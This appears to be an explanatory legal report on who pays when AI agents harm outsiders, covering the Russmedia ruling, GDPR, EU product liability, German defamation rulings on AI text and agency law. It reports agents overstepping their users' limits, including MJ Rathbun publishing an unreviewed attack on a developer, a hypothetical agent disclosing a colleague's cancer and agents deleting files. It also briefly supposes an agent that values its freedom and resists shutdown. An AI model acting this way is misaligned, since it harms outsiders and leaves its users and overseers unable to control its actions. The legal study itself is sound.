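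This could help victims of sexual deepfakes such as Joanne Chew. But the ban on use applies to deployers, so a private person who makes such images without pay seems to escape it on a literal reading of Article 2(10). The European Parliament and Council note that criminal law and national remedies for violations of privacy and dignity still apply. The Act places no comparable duty on agent makers to prevent false accusations or the disclosure of someone's illness.

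## What do the platforms where agents publish owe?

A platform that publishes an agent's post can be a data controller alongside the user, and it may have to check some posts before they appear. The Court of Justice established this on 2 December 2025 in Russmedia, a case about a false sexual advertisement on a Romanian marketplace. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how much of the ruling applies to social networks. GitHub, where MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh, probably has fewer duties under the ruling, and closed messaging groups have hardly any.

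### A false advertisement in Romania

On 1 August 2018, an unidentified person posted an advertisement on publi24.ro, a site that allowed anonymous advertisements. It presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her phone number and photographs used without her consent. After she complained, the site's owner, Russmedia Digital, removed the advertisement in less than an hour. But other websites had already reproduced it, naming the original source, and their copies stayed online, according to the Court of Justice's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026).

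The woman, whom the Court calls X, sued. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000 for non-financial harm. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Data protection* (2025), the Specialised Court of Cluj reversed this on appeal because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host that was not liable for its users' content. X appealed again, and the Court of Appeal of Cluj asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

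### The hosting exemption

The EU created the hosting exemption in its e-Commerce Directive of 2000. A host, meaning a service that stores information for its users, was not liable for illegal information it didn't know about, as long as it promptly removed the information or blocked access after finding out. Member states also could not require hosts to monitor everything they stored. The Danish version of the Court's judgment, *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), reproduces both rules. They are now in Articles 6 and 8 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's current law on online platforms.

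These rules support a system of notice and removal. Someone who objects to a post reports it, and the platform decides whether it is illegal. A platform that promptly removes an illegal post is not liable for the time before the report. In *A General Obligation to Monitor* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Erik Tuchtfeld credits this system with letting everyone publish online without the prior selection that newspapers and broadcasters make.

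Russmedia had done what the system required. X still could not get the copies removed.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court in February 2025, would have left the system largely intact. He thought a marketplace could use the exemption if its role was neutral and purely technical, according to the Court's press release. He considered the marketplace only a processor, under the GDPR, of the data in the advertisements. Euronews (2025) reported that, in his view, it had to protect those data but did not have to check advertisements systematically before publication. According to the law firm Schjødt, he also thought a marketplace could reserve the right to use its customers' material and still be neutral, depending on how it used that right.

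### Why the marketplace was a controller

The Court disagreed. A controller must influence the processing for its own purposes, and the Court found evidence of such purposes in Russmedia's terms and conditions, which allowed the company to copy, change, translate, remove or pass on advertisements without giving a valid reason. Russmedia was therefore publishing at least partly for its own commercial purposes. It also helped determine the means of publication, because it ran the site and decided how to present and classify advertisements and how long to show them.

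Russmedia clearly did not share the advertiser's aim of harming X, but the Court answered that the company had made the publication easier by allowing anonymous advertisements. This idea of joint control is broader than the one in Fashion ID. The retailer in that case at least knew that the Like button sent data to Facebook, while Russmedia knew nothing about this advertisement until X complained.

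A platform might try to avoid becoming a controller by claiming fewer rights over its users' posts. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, says it is unclear whether this would work, because the Court seemed to list its criteria as alternatives. A site that claims few rights could still be a controller because of how it promotes posts.

### Checks before publication

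As joint controllers, Russmedia and the advertiser each had to be able to show that the publication was lawful and the data accurate. The Court then set out what a marketplace must do if it knows, or ought to know, that people are liable to place advertisements containing sensitive data. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), in *X v Russmedia Digital SRL and Inform Media Press SRL*, reproduces the ruling. Before publication, the operator must:

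1. identify advertisements that contain sensitive data
2. check whether the advertiser is the person whose sensitive data appear in the advertisement
3. refuse to publish if not, unless the advertiser can show that this person gave explicit consent or that another exception applies

Sensitive data include information about someone's health, religion or sex life. Woods points out that a claim about a person's sex life counts even if it is false. An illness that an agent invents for a real person should therefore get the same protection as a genuine diagnosis.

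The operator must also take measures to stop other sites from copying such advertisements. Woods reads this as a duty to do what is possible, so a platform is not automatically at fault when someone copies a page. In X's case, the parties disputed whether Russmedia had passed the advertisement on or other sites had copied it themselves.

The Court required checks in advance because anyone can copy what is on the open internet, and the person concerned may then never get it erased. X's experience is good evidence for this, because even a one-hour response was too slow.

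Russmedia could not rely on the hosting exemption for breaches of the GDPR, because the directive did not apply to data protection. It could still use the exemption against other claims, such as those about copyright. The Court also said the new checks were not the general monitoring the directive prohibited. It left the Romanian judges to decide whether X gets her €7,000.

### How far does the ruling reach?

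Korpisaari (2026), in *The CJEU's Russmedia Judgment*, says that a marketplace operator "may" be a joint controller, so whether it is one depends on how the platform works. Michael FitzGerald, in Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), notes that within weeks of the ruling, people were interpreting it in very different ways.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarised the ruling as a duty to screen content for personal data, which is wider than the Court's order, which concerned sensitive data. A commentary on LexBlog reads the ruling more narrowly, tying it to the sensitivity of X's data and the way Russmedia ran its site. The narrower reading fits the duties better, since the Court justified them by the severity of the risk. It fits the definition of a controller less well, because many commercial platforms claim broad rights over posts and decide how to display them.

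The Digital Services Act might also change the outcome, because it is "without prejudice" to the GDPR, whereas the old directive did "not apply" to data protection. Woods is unsure whether it would, but in *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms*, the law firm Linklaters expects the same result. A platform would be unwise to rely on the new wording.

The most detailed guidance on social networks comes from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, in *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (2026). The commissioner considers a network a controller if it spreads personal content in its own interest, for instance by ranking posts for commercial gain. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google's reviews may all meet this test. The duties then depend on the account:

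- For purely commercial accounts, the network should check for sensitive data before publication and may have to identify the account holder. Accounts run by organisations can face similar checks.
- For private accounts, it normally need not do either, because checking everyone's posts would interfere too much with free expression.
- After a justified complaint, it must remove the post and take reasonable steps against recognisably identical ones, whatever the type of account.

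On this view, the social network did not have to stop Marta's agent from publishing the news of Jonas's cancer. Jonas would have to find the post and report it, probably after his colleagues had read it. The network would then have to remove it and try to stop it from reappearing.

Agents make that last duty harder to fulfil. In an earlier case against Facebook, the Court held that platforms could be ordered to remove equivalent posts, but not if the differences forced them to assess the content afresh. A filter can catch a copied post, but it may miss the same news once an agent has rewritten it. Suspending the agent's access until Marta has corrected its instructions would probably work better than searching for each new version.

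A German case may clarify what platforms owe after a complaint. Renate Künast, a former minister, sued Meta over a Facebook meme with her picture and an invented quotation. Meta removed the meme when she reported it but refused to prevent similar posts. She won in the lower courts, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice suspended the case to wait for the ruling in Russmedia. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to the law firm Loschelder (2026).

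### Code hosts and sites for agents

Neither the Court nor the Hamburg commissioner dealt with code hosts or sites built for agents, so the duties of these platforms have to be inferred. A code host that only serves a blog at an address the blog's owner chose has less influence than a marketplace that classifies advertisements. If the host recommends posts or uses them for its own business, it looks more like a controller. But people don't normally use code hosts to publish details of someone's health or sex life, so it is harder to argue that the host should expect sensitive data.

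The claims about Shambaugh's motives were probably not sensitive data, so even a platform with all of Russmedia's duties might not have had to stop the post. GitHub would have had to remove unlawful personal data after a complaint if European law applied and GitHub was a data controller. The Hamburg commissioner would extend the duty to prevent reposting to cover serious defamation, but not the duty to check posts in advance, because software cannot reliably judge which accusations are serious enough.

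MoltMatch, the dating site for agents, is much closer to Publi24. Dating profiles often reveal someone's sexual orientation, and a dating site's operator ought to know that. The "June Wu" profile used photographs of June Chong, who had not agreed to it. Under Russmedia, a European site like this would probably have to check that the person pictured had agreed to the profile. It would not matter whether a human or an agent had set it up.

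A platform may also supply the agent that publishes on it. Meta's Muse, for example, can manage listings on Meta's marketplace. The hosting exemption covers information provided by users, unless they act under the host's authority or control. If Muse wrote something harmful that its user had never seen, the person harmed could argue that Meta had supplied the text, and Meta could reply that Muse was acting for the user. No court has settled this, but an independent host has a stronger claim to the exemption than one that publishes its own agent's work.

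### Who stands behind the account?

Checking the identity of an agent's account means finding the human or company behind it. The Hamburg commissioner explains that the Court gave two legal reasons for such checks: controllers must identify themselves to people, and one joint controller cannot remain anonymous to the other. GitHub requires a valid email address, but that would hardly be enough, since it did not help anyone find MJ Rathbun's operator.

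A platform could instead require each agent account to be linked to a verified person. The platform could keep that person's name private, but it would need to be able to contact them and disclose their identity when the law requires it. Shambaugh would then have had a way to find the operator. The check might not have prevented the attack, because according to the operator, nobody read the post before it was published.

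A platform can prevent some harm by checking whether the account holder is the person described in the post. If Publi24 had verified the advertiser, it could have seen that the advertiser was not X. With Marta's agent, the platform would see that the account belongs to Marta but the medical news is about Jonas, so it would need proof of his consent. The agent's statement that he agreed is weak evidence, because a model can generate one whether or not it is true. The platform should therefore ask Jonas directly or refuse the post.

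A platform also can't easily confirm that a user has approved a post. A confirmation link sent to Marta's mailbox doesn't help if the agent can open her mail and follow links. She would have to confirm in a way the agent can't, such as with a fingerprint on her phone. Even then, she may approve the post without reading it, because people who receive many such requests may stop reading them.

The platform also has to recognise the agent. It could look for the machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires, or ask users to declare agent accounts. But an agent that posts through its user's ordinary account may look just like the user, and people who want to avoid checks have little reason to declare the agent.

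The Hamburg commissioner's leniency towards private accounts may not fully apply to agents. It protects individuals who express opinions, which includes someone who dictates a complaint to an agent, but the case for leniency is weaker when no human has read the post. The commissioner also considers the risk in each case, so a platform could justify stricter checks on an account that publishes day and night without review. A blanket rule for agents would be harder to defend, since some people cannot write without such tools.

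### Is checking in advance too high a price?

Critics object that a platform can find sensitive advertisements only by examining all of them, which looks like general monitoring. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, finds it odd that the Court denied this was general monitoring while holding that the directive's rules did not apply. Tuchtfeld notes that the Court took 41 paragraphs to approve copyright filters in 2022, relying on detailed safeguards for free expression. In Russmedia, it did not examine whether the filters were compatible with free expression. This is a serious omission, even if the outcome was right for X.

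Supporters of the judgment give more weight to the victim. In *EuGH-Urteil in der Rechtssache Russmedia* (2025), the data protection commissioners of Berlin and Hamburg welcomed it as strengthening people's rights. Woods also thinks the judgment builds on earlier cases and depends heavily on the sensitive data involved. Hamburg's later guidance would spare most private users from advance checks. That is a sensible compromise, but the Court did not distinguish between private and commercial accounts, and the guidance does not bind judges.

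Keller also worries about anonymity. Publi24 has a "Matrimonial" section that seems to include advertisements by sex workers, and identity checks could turn such sites into registers of sex workers. Some might turn to more dangerous ways of finding clients. The Court, however, said that checks reduce advertisers' "feeling of impunity". Both points are persuasive, and they favour collecting identities only where the risk is high and keeping them confidential.

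Platforms may also remove too much, because deleting a lawful post is often cheaper than defending it. Keller reports that people have asked Google to remove nearly seven million web pages from its search results since 2014, and that Google considered 3.2 million of those requests invalid. The figures come from Google, where Keller was once a lawyer, and they show unfounded demands rather than wrongful removals. Still, a small platform might give in to such demands, and agents can file complaints as easily as they publish posts.

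People whose posts are removed may also find it harder to object. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to notify these users and let them appeal, but courts and regulators have said that the GDPR generally prohibits such notices when search engines remove results. Keller worries that the same restriction could extend to other platforms. She also expects big companies to cope better than local advertising sites, because they already have filters.

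British platforms may find it easier to argue that the hosting exemption protects them from data protection claims. Woods explains that UK courts can take Russmedia into account but need not follow it, and an older Northern Irish case suggested that the exemption could apply to such claims.

### Public posts and closed groups

Both the user and the platform can be responsible for a public post, but neither may have any duties when the message goes to a closed group. The table shows what would happen if Marta's agent shared the news about Jonas in different places.

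| Where the news appears | Marta's position | The platform's position |
|---|---|---|
| A public advertisement on a marketplace | Controller | Joint controller if run like Publi24; must check first if it should expect sensitive data |
| Her public social media profile | Controller | Probably a joint controller; must act after a complaint |
| A closed group of 12 friends | Very probably exempt | Probably no duty to check the post |
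| A closed group of 4,000 people | Doubtful | Unclear, but Russmedia concerned public posts |

The Hamburg commissioner applies Russmedia only where users make content available to an unlimited number of people. Making content available that widely also takes a private person outside the household exemption. After a public post, Jonas would therefore have two possible controllers to claim against, the platform and the private person, and might be able to claim his full loss from either.

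In a closed group, the platform still has GDPR duties for its own uses of the messages, such as advertising. But those duties don't require it to ask Jonas before it delivers the news to a dozen of his friends. If the platform encrypts messages so that only the members can read them, it can't check their content on its servers, so any safeguard would have to be in the agent.

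## Who compensates the person harmed?

Jonas has a fair chance of compensation if Marta's agent posts news of his cancer on her public profile, because under data protection law there are then several parties he could sue. If the agent sends the same news to 12 friends, he may get nothing. The EU's new rules on defective products cover deleted photographs but not lost privacy or a damaged reputation. Claims against the user depend on national law, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made some of these claims easier to prove.

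### Claims under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR lets anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation claim compensation from the controller or processor. The damage can be financial, such as a lost job, or non-material, such as distress. In Österreichische Post (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove a breach, damage, and a causal link between them, but that the damage does not have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

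A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage. Users who have lost the household exemption would find it hard to prove this by blaming the agent. In a 2024 case, a German lawyer sued the legal database company juris for sending advertising after the lawyer had objected. The Court held that a controller cannot avoid liability merely by saying that someone under its authority ignored instructions. That case concerned human staff, but it would be odd to excuse a controller more readily when an AI agent, rather than an employee, ignores instructions.

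Processors face less risk than controllers, because they are liable only if they break duties that the GDPR places specifically on processors or disregard the controller's lawful instructions.

If several controllers or processors are responsible for the same damage, each is liable for all of it, and whoever pays can recover the others' shares. After a public post, Jonas could therefore claim the full sum from the company that hosts the agent, even if Marta has no money, provided the company is a controller and shares responsibility for the damage. The company could then demand Marta's share from her.

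Jonas has a less certain claim against the social network, even if it is a joint controller under the Russmedia ruling. Hamburg's commissioner says networks need not normally check private accounts' posts in advance. If that is right, a network that removes the post promptly after Jonas complains may have broken no rule, in which case it would owe him nothing.

If the agent tells only 12 friends, Marta is very probably exempt from the GDPR. Jonas could still sue the company that hosts the agent, but only for damage caused by the company's own breach. If the company never told him that it was processing his messages, he would have to show that he would have kept his illness out of the email had he known, which is plausible but hard to prove. He would have a better claim if the company had unlawfully stored a note about his health and the agent had used it to write to the friends. If Marta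 runs a downloaded model at home, he probably has no GDPR claim against anyone.

Even a successful claim may not bring in much money. The woman in Russmedia was still seeking her €7,000 seven years after the advertisement appeared.

### Claims for a defective product

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, even if nobody proves that they were careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the directive, software clearly counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and companies that supply AI systems count as manufacturers. Any individual who suffers damage can claim, so Jonas does not need to have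 bought the agent.

Several of the rules suit agents well. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large can expect, and a court must consider foreseeable use, including users' lapses of concentration. If an agent deletes files after its user clicks through a permission prompt, the maker can't simply blame the user for clicking. Adding a warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe either. A manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that follows, which weakens the obvious defence that nobody told the agent to do it.

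The maker of a defective agent owes the victim the full amount even if someone other than the victim contributed to the damage, for example if Marta was careless or a hacker took over a badly secured agent. The maker can't limit this liability through its terms of service. If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the agent's importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU.

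The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses.
- A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
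- If the case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The maker can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

The directive does not cover most of the harm that agents have done to outsiders. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that nobody uses for work. Privacy violations and pure financial loss, meaning lost money without any injury or damaged property, do not create liability under the directive by themselves. The directive does not list damage to reputation either.

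Jonas therefore can't claim merely because his colleagues learned about his cancer. If the exposure made him clinically depressed, he could argue that this was a psychological injury. He would still have to show that the agent was unsafe in the directive's sense, and the maker could reply that the safety test protects health and property, not privacy. The maker might also point out that the directive does not treat information as a product, but this argument is weak if the agent itself sent the message, because Jonas would then be complaining about what the software did.

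The clearest case is an agent deleting a shared folder of family photographs. A relative could claim the cost of recovering the pictures, though there may be no financial loss to claim if a free backup exists. If the relative also used the files for freelance work, the claim fails, because data used even partly for professional purposes is excluded. A laptop used for both work and private life would still be covered as property.

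The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply without any commercial activity. Volunteers who publish an agent's code this way owe no compensation under it, but a company that builds their code into a product it sells is liable for defects in that code. Makers lose the exemption if they charge for the software, or if they supply it in exchange for personal data and use that data for anything besides improving security, compatibility and the like.

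The user is unlikely to be a defendant here. Hennis notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (2026) that anyone who substantially modifies a product and then puts it into service can count as its manufacturer. But putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, so the rule should not apply to a hobbyist who rewrites an agent's personality file at home.

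Agents already on the market, such as OpenClaw (released in November 2025), stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified agent counts as a new product, and the modification can come from an update or from the AI system's continuous learning. Makers and victims will probably argue about which updates are substantial.

### How careful must the user be?

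In most European countries, a person who carelessly causes harm must pay for it if the law protects against that kind of harm. English negligence law, for example, rarely compensates pure financial loss. The German civil code protects a list of interests, such as health and property, and German courts have added a general right of personality that covers private life and reputation. Jonas would therefore have a better claim against a careless user in Germany than under English negligence law, though in England he could sue for misuse of private information instead.

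No court seems to have ruled yet on how much care private people owe when they let an agent run unattended. Courts usually consider how likely and how serious the harm was and how easily the defendant could have prevented it. An agent that summarises its user's mail needs little supervision, but one that can publish under the user's name needs more, and approving a post that mentions a real person takes only seconds. Public warnings, such as the Dutch authority's about OpenClaw, also make it harder for a defendant to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

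By these standards, the operator of MJ Rathbun looks careless for letting the agent publish posts the operator hadn't read. Their decision to leave it running after it attacked Scott Shambaugh is the hardest to defend. For their conduct before the attack, they can at least say that nothing in their instructions called for one.

Matt Robb has a better defence. He chose "Allow Always" on a prompt he found easy to overlook, in a product from one of the world's largest companies. An ordinary consumer can reasonably expect such a product not to invite strangers to an empty home. Even if that defence failed, the man who came for the keyboard would probably get nothing from Robb, because the law rarely compensates people for a wasted evening.

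Victims have a harder time getting compensation when the user was careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to others. Suppose Marta reviews every post, keeps her accounts separate and installs every update, and the agent still sends out Jonas's news. She has done nothing wrong, so Jonas bears the loss unless a company is liable for it.

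If millions of people connect an agent to their mailbox and very few cause harm, a court is unlikely to call doing so unreasonable in itself. The case for carelessness is stronger when the agent has unusually broad access and can act without the user's approval.

The law could also treat the agent like an employee. Employers often have to pay for wrongs that their staff commit at work, even if the employer was careful. The security expert Schneier argues in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Schneier's best example is Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it lost.

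That is a sensible result for an airline, which chose to put a chatbot in front of its customers and can spread the cost over all of them, but it is less obviously sensible for Marta, who has no way to spread the cost. There is also a technical difficulty. An employer normally pays for a wrong that the employee committed, but software has no legal duties to breach, so it cannot commit one. A court could avoid this by treating the agent's acts as the user's own, but it would then have to decide whether the user was at fault for acts they did not expect.

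### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI, but later withdrew it. The directive would not have made anyone liable without fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have reduced the evidence claimants needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

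Even if Jonas proves that Marta carelessly switched off approval for posts, he must still prove that this led the agent to publish the news, and the relevant logs are on her computer or the maker's servers. The presumption could have let a court assume that causal link. The proposal also covered any harm for which national law allows compensation, so it could have helped with the privacy and reputation claims that the new product rules leave out.

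But it would have done less against private users than its name suggests. Under Article 4(6) of the proposal, the presumption applied to someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when required and able to do so. MJ Rathbun's operator, who customised the agent and arranged for it to run around the clock, might have met this test, but a user who kept the default settings probably would not have. The power to order evidence covered only high-risk systems, and most personal assistants are not high-risk.

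The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. Poland, which chaired the member states' negotiations at the time, was interested in continuing the work, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The official notice of withdrawal appeared on 6 October 2025.

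Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, argued that the AI Liability Directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Each country would have fitted the directive into its own law of fault, but without it the countries still have different laws, and nothing requires any of them to help claimants with proof outside product liability.

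### Whose words are they?

Liability for defamation often depends less on care than on who published the statement. In England, a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation but generally does not have to prove that the publisher was careless. If an agent wrote the statement, a court must first decide whose statement it is. German courts have gone furthest on this question.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing false claims about two publishing companies in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. In LG München I (2026), the publishers showed that Google itself suggested the German word for "scam" when someone typed one publisher's name. The overview then answered "yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. It associated the publishers with businesses they said they had no connection to, and none of the web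 pages it cited made that association.

The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, so Google could not use the hosting exemption. The AI had written new claims in its own words and structure rather than just listing other people's pages. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Google objected that users could follow the links and check, but the court said this did not excuse a statement that was complete in itself. The judges also worried that the publishers would be left without protection, because they could not sue the cited websites for claims those websites had never made.

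The ruling was an interim order to stop and awarded the publishers no money. German law does not require fault for such an order, but it generally does for damages. The publishers' complaints could help with a later claim for damages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google did not check the overview against its sources even after the publishers complained by letter, email and through Google's own form. Google said in June that it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

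Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews in a trade mark case. A perfume company objected to overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court did not treat the overviews as Google's own commercial communication, because they stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. The law firm does not think the rulings necessarily conflict. The more an AI's text goes beyond its sources, the more likely a court is to attribute it to the provider.

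The Munich reasoning extends most easily to what an agent tells its own user. If Marta asks a hosted agent about a neighbour and it invents a criminal record for him or her, the company hosting the agent has supplied a new statement through a system it controls, much as Google did.

A post that the agent publishes for Marta is different, because readers see her name on it. Under the German test, content counts as a person's own if a reasonable reader would think that person has taken responsibility for it, so the post is probably hers. Marta also chooses the agent's task, accounts and settings, which gives her an influence over the result that someone typing a search into Google does not have.

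An earlier Hamburg case supports this. In August 2025, the chatbot Grok posted on the social network X that several German organisations depended heavily on state funding. An association denied receiving any such money and asked for an injunction. In LG Hamburg (2025), the court held that the account's operator was responsible for posts written by AI, because the operator had made them its own by presenting them on its account.

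Grok's account openly belonged to an AI, but this did not protect the operator. The court even thought that users would give the posts extra weight because Grok described its answers as fact-based. So giving an agent its own name and profile, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, probably won't free its user from responsibility. But the court decided the case without a hearing and wrote only two sentences on this point, and the operator was a company running its own chatbot rather than a hobbyist using someone else's.

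Holding the user responsible doesn't necessarily protect the maker. German law also allows injunctions against anyone who knowingly contributes to a violation and could legally prevent it. That might include a company that hosts an agent and ignores a complaint about its posts, but probably not volunteers who can't access the copies of their software.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees these German cases as part of a trend that includes rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may soon rule. In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender. None of these cases involves an agent acting for a private person.

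### The United States relies on lawsuits

The US government wants the threat of lawsuits, rather than new rules, to make AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which legal experts doubted that existing law could do this.

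At a conference on 25 September, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, compared agents to tools and said he would resist describing them as actors that "break loose", according to Hennis. He said that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, later reviews of the records showed that the systems had followed someone's instructions. On that view, whoever gave the instructions is responsible.

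Bessent's approach suggests that the developer is responsible, and Ferguson's may suggest that the user is. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to blog and respond to comments. One can describe the attack as a way of following those instructions, but instructions that broad could cover almost anything an agent does. Ferguson's principle works much better if a person asked for the harmful act itself. His remarks were also not a formal rule, and Reuters took them to be about developers who instruct agents.

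The experts see gaps on both sides. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if an agent acted on its own. According to Stanciuc, the Houston law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being liable for it under existing law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, wrote on 2 December that important gaps remain, especially for model developers. Researchers at Harvard have made a similar point about open-source models. With thousands of modified copies in use, responsibility is diffuse unless the creator was malicious or extremely careless, according to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

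Section 230, a US law of 1996, can also complicate defamation claims. It protects any "provider or user" of an online service from being treated as the publisher of someone else's information. Someone like MJ Rathbun's operator might argue that the model developer supplied the words. That argument seems weak if the user set up the agent and its blog, since more than one party can be responsible for creating a text, but the user and the developer could still blame each other.

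Members of Congress have proposed making developers liable in more cases. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. It would not help Shambaugh, because the agent attacked his reputation and not his computer. A draft by Representative Lori Trahan goes further and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

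Lawsuits can put pressure on a company that hosts millions of agents, because it is easy to find and has money. They put much less pressure on an anonymous person running an agent on a home computer, and the victim may spend more to identify that person than a court would award.

### Where the victim has nobody to sue

A victim with a good claim can still receive nothing if no company is liable and the user is anonymous or has no money. EU countries may set up funds for victims of defective products in such cases, but they don't have to, and these funds would not cover harm to privacy or reputation. The table shows which European routes to compensation apply to each of the four kinds of harm.

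| Harm | GDPR | Product liability | National claim against the user | No solvent defendant if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, such as Jonas's cancer | Yes, against any controller in breach, but not an exempt user | No, unless it causes a recognised illness | Possible in countries that protect private facts | The agent runs on a downloaded model, tells a closed group, and the user has no money |
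| Falsehood, such as the attack on Shambaugh | Yes for people, but not for companies | No, unless it causes a recognised illness | Defamation, if the victim can identify the user | The user is anonymous or has no money, and the platform removes the post promptly |
| Intrusion, such as prying or repeated messages | Only if a controller is in breach | No, unless it causes a recognised illness | Harassment or breach of privacy, if serious enough | The user is exempt and has no money, and no company is in breach |
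| Loss of money or property, such as deleted photographs | Only if a GDPR breach caused the loss | Yes for private property and data, but not for lost money alone | Negligence, though often not for lost money alone | Volunteers made the software, and the user was careful or has no money |

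## How should duties be divided among users, developers and platforms?

An agent should have to stop and ask before it publishes anything about another person, and whoever can most easily provide that safeguard should usually be responsible if it is missing. This is likely to be the developer for a hosted agent, and more often the user for software run at home. The household exemption's tests of publication, audience and purpose can show when extra care is needed, but they are a poor way to decide who should be liable. It would be better to increase the user's duties with the size of the audience and the developer's duties with the agent's autonomy, though this would be harder to apply.

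### The user as principal

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as a lawyer acting for a client. The client is the principal and is generally responsible for what the lawyer does within the authority the client gave. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) examines how well these rules suit software.

Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction leaves out which platform to use, what to sell and how to find customers. Human agents get vague instructions too. American agency law gives them authority for acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, but requires them to interpret instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask the principal for clarification.

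Marta told her agent to post news for her friends, which clearly covers the party. It probably doesn't cover Jonas's cancer, because a reasonable assistant would have left that out or asked first. So Marta could argue that she never authorised the worst part of the post. This is a problem for victims, because the more unreasonable an agent's act is, the more easily the user can disown it. Jonas could at least sue a human assistant who went too far.

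Agency law also protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent has authority. That might help someone like Usman, who agreed to buy a keyboard from what looked like Matt Robb himself. It does little for Jonas, who made no agreement and only appeared in the post.

Kolt points out that punishing an AI agent with fines or prison can't deter it, because agents don't by default value money or freedom. Developers could try to train an agent to care about its own money, but its interests might then conflict with the user's. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

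In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, set up to advise the European Commission, rejected the related idea of making AI systems legal persons so that victims could sue them. It gave the example of a self-driving car that is itself liable for accidents. Somebody would still have to give the car money or buy it insurance, and if the money ran out, victims would go after whoever benefited from the car.

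The group preferred that anyone who uses autonomous technology in place of a human helper be liable for it to the same extent as for the helper. Software can't be careless in the legal sense, so the group suggested comparing its performance with the standard for a human doing the same job. Once machines outperform people, it would be compared with similar machines on the market. By that test, the post about Jonas was clearly substandard. But countries differ on when someone is liable for a helper, and the defendant is usually an employer, so Marta might still not be liable.

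### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) argue in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that liability should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who can minimise the harm at the lowest cost. They expect autonomous systems to shift control from users to producers, and they argue that liability should shift too. They would still leave some liability with users, because users decide when to use a system and benefit from exposing others to its risks.

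The right split depends on how the parties' precautions work together. Sometimes care by either party is enough to prevent the harm. If a court divides the damage in half in such a case, each party considers only half the harm when deciding what to spend on safety, and both may spend too little. Making one party liable for everything is better. Even if the law picks the wrong one, that party can pay the other to take the precaution. This might work between two companies, but Marta can hardly negotiate with the company that runs her agent.

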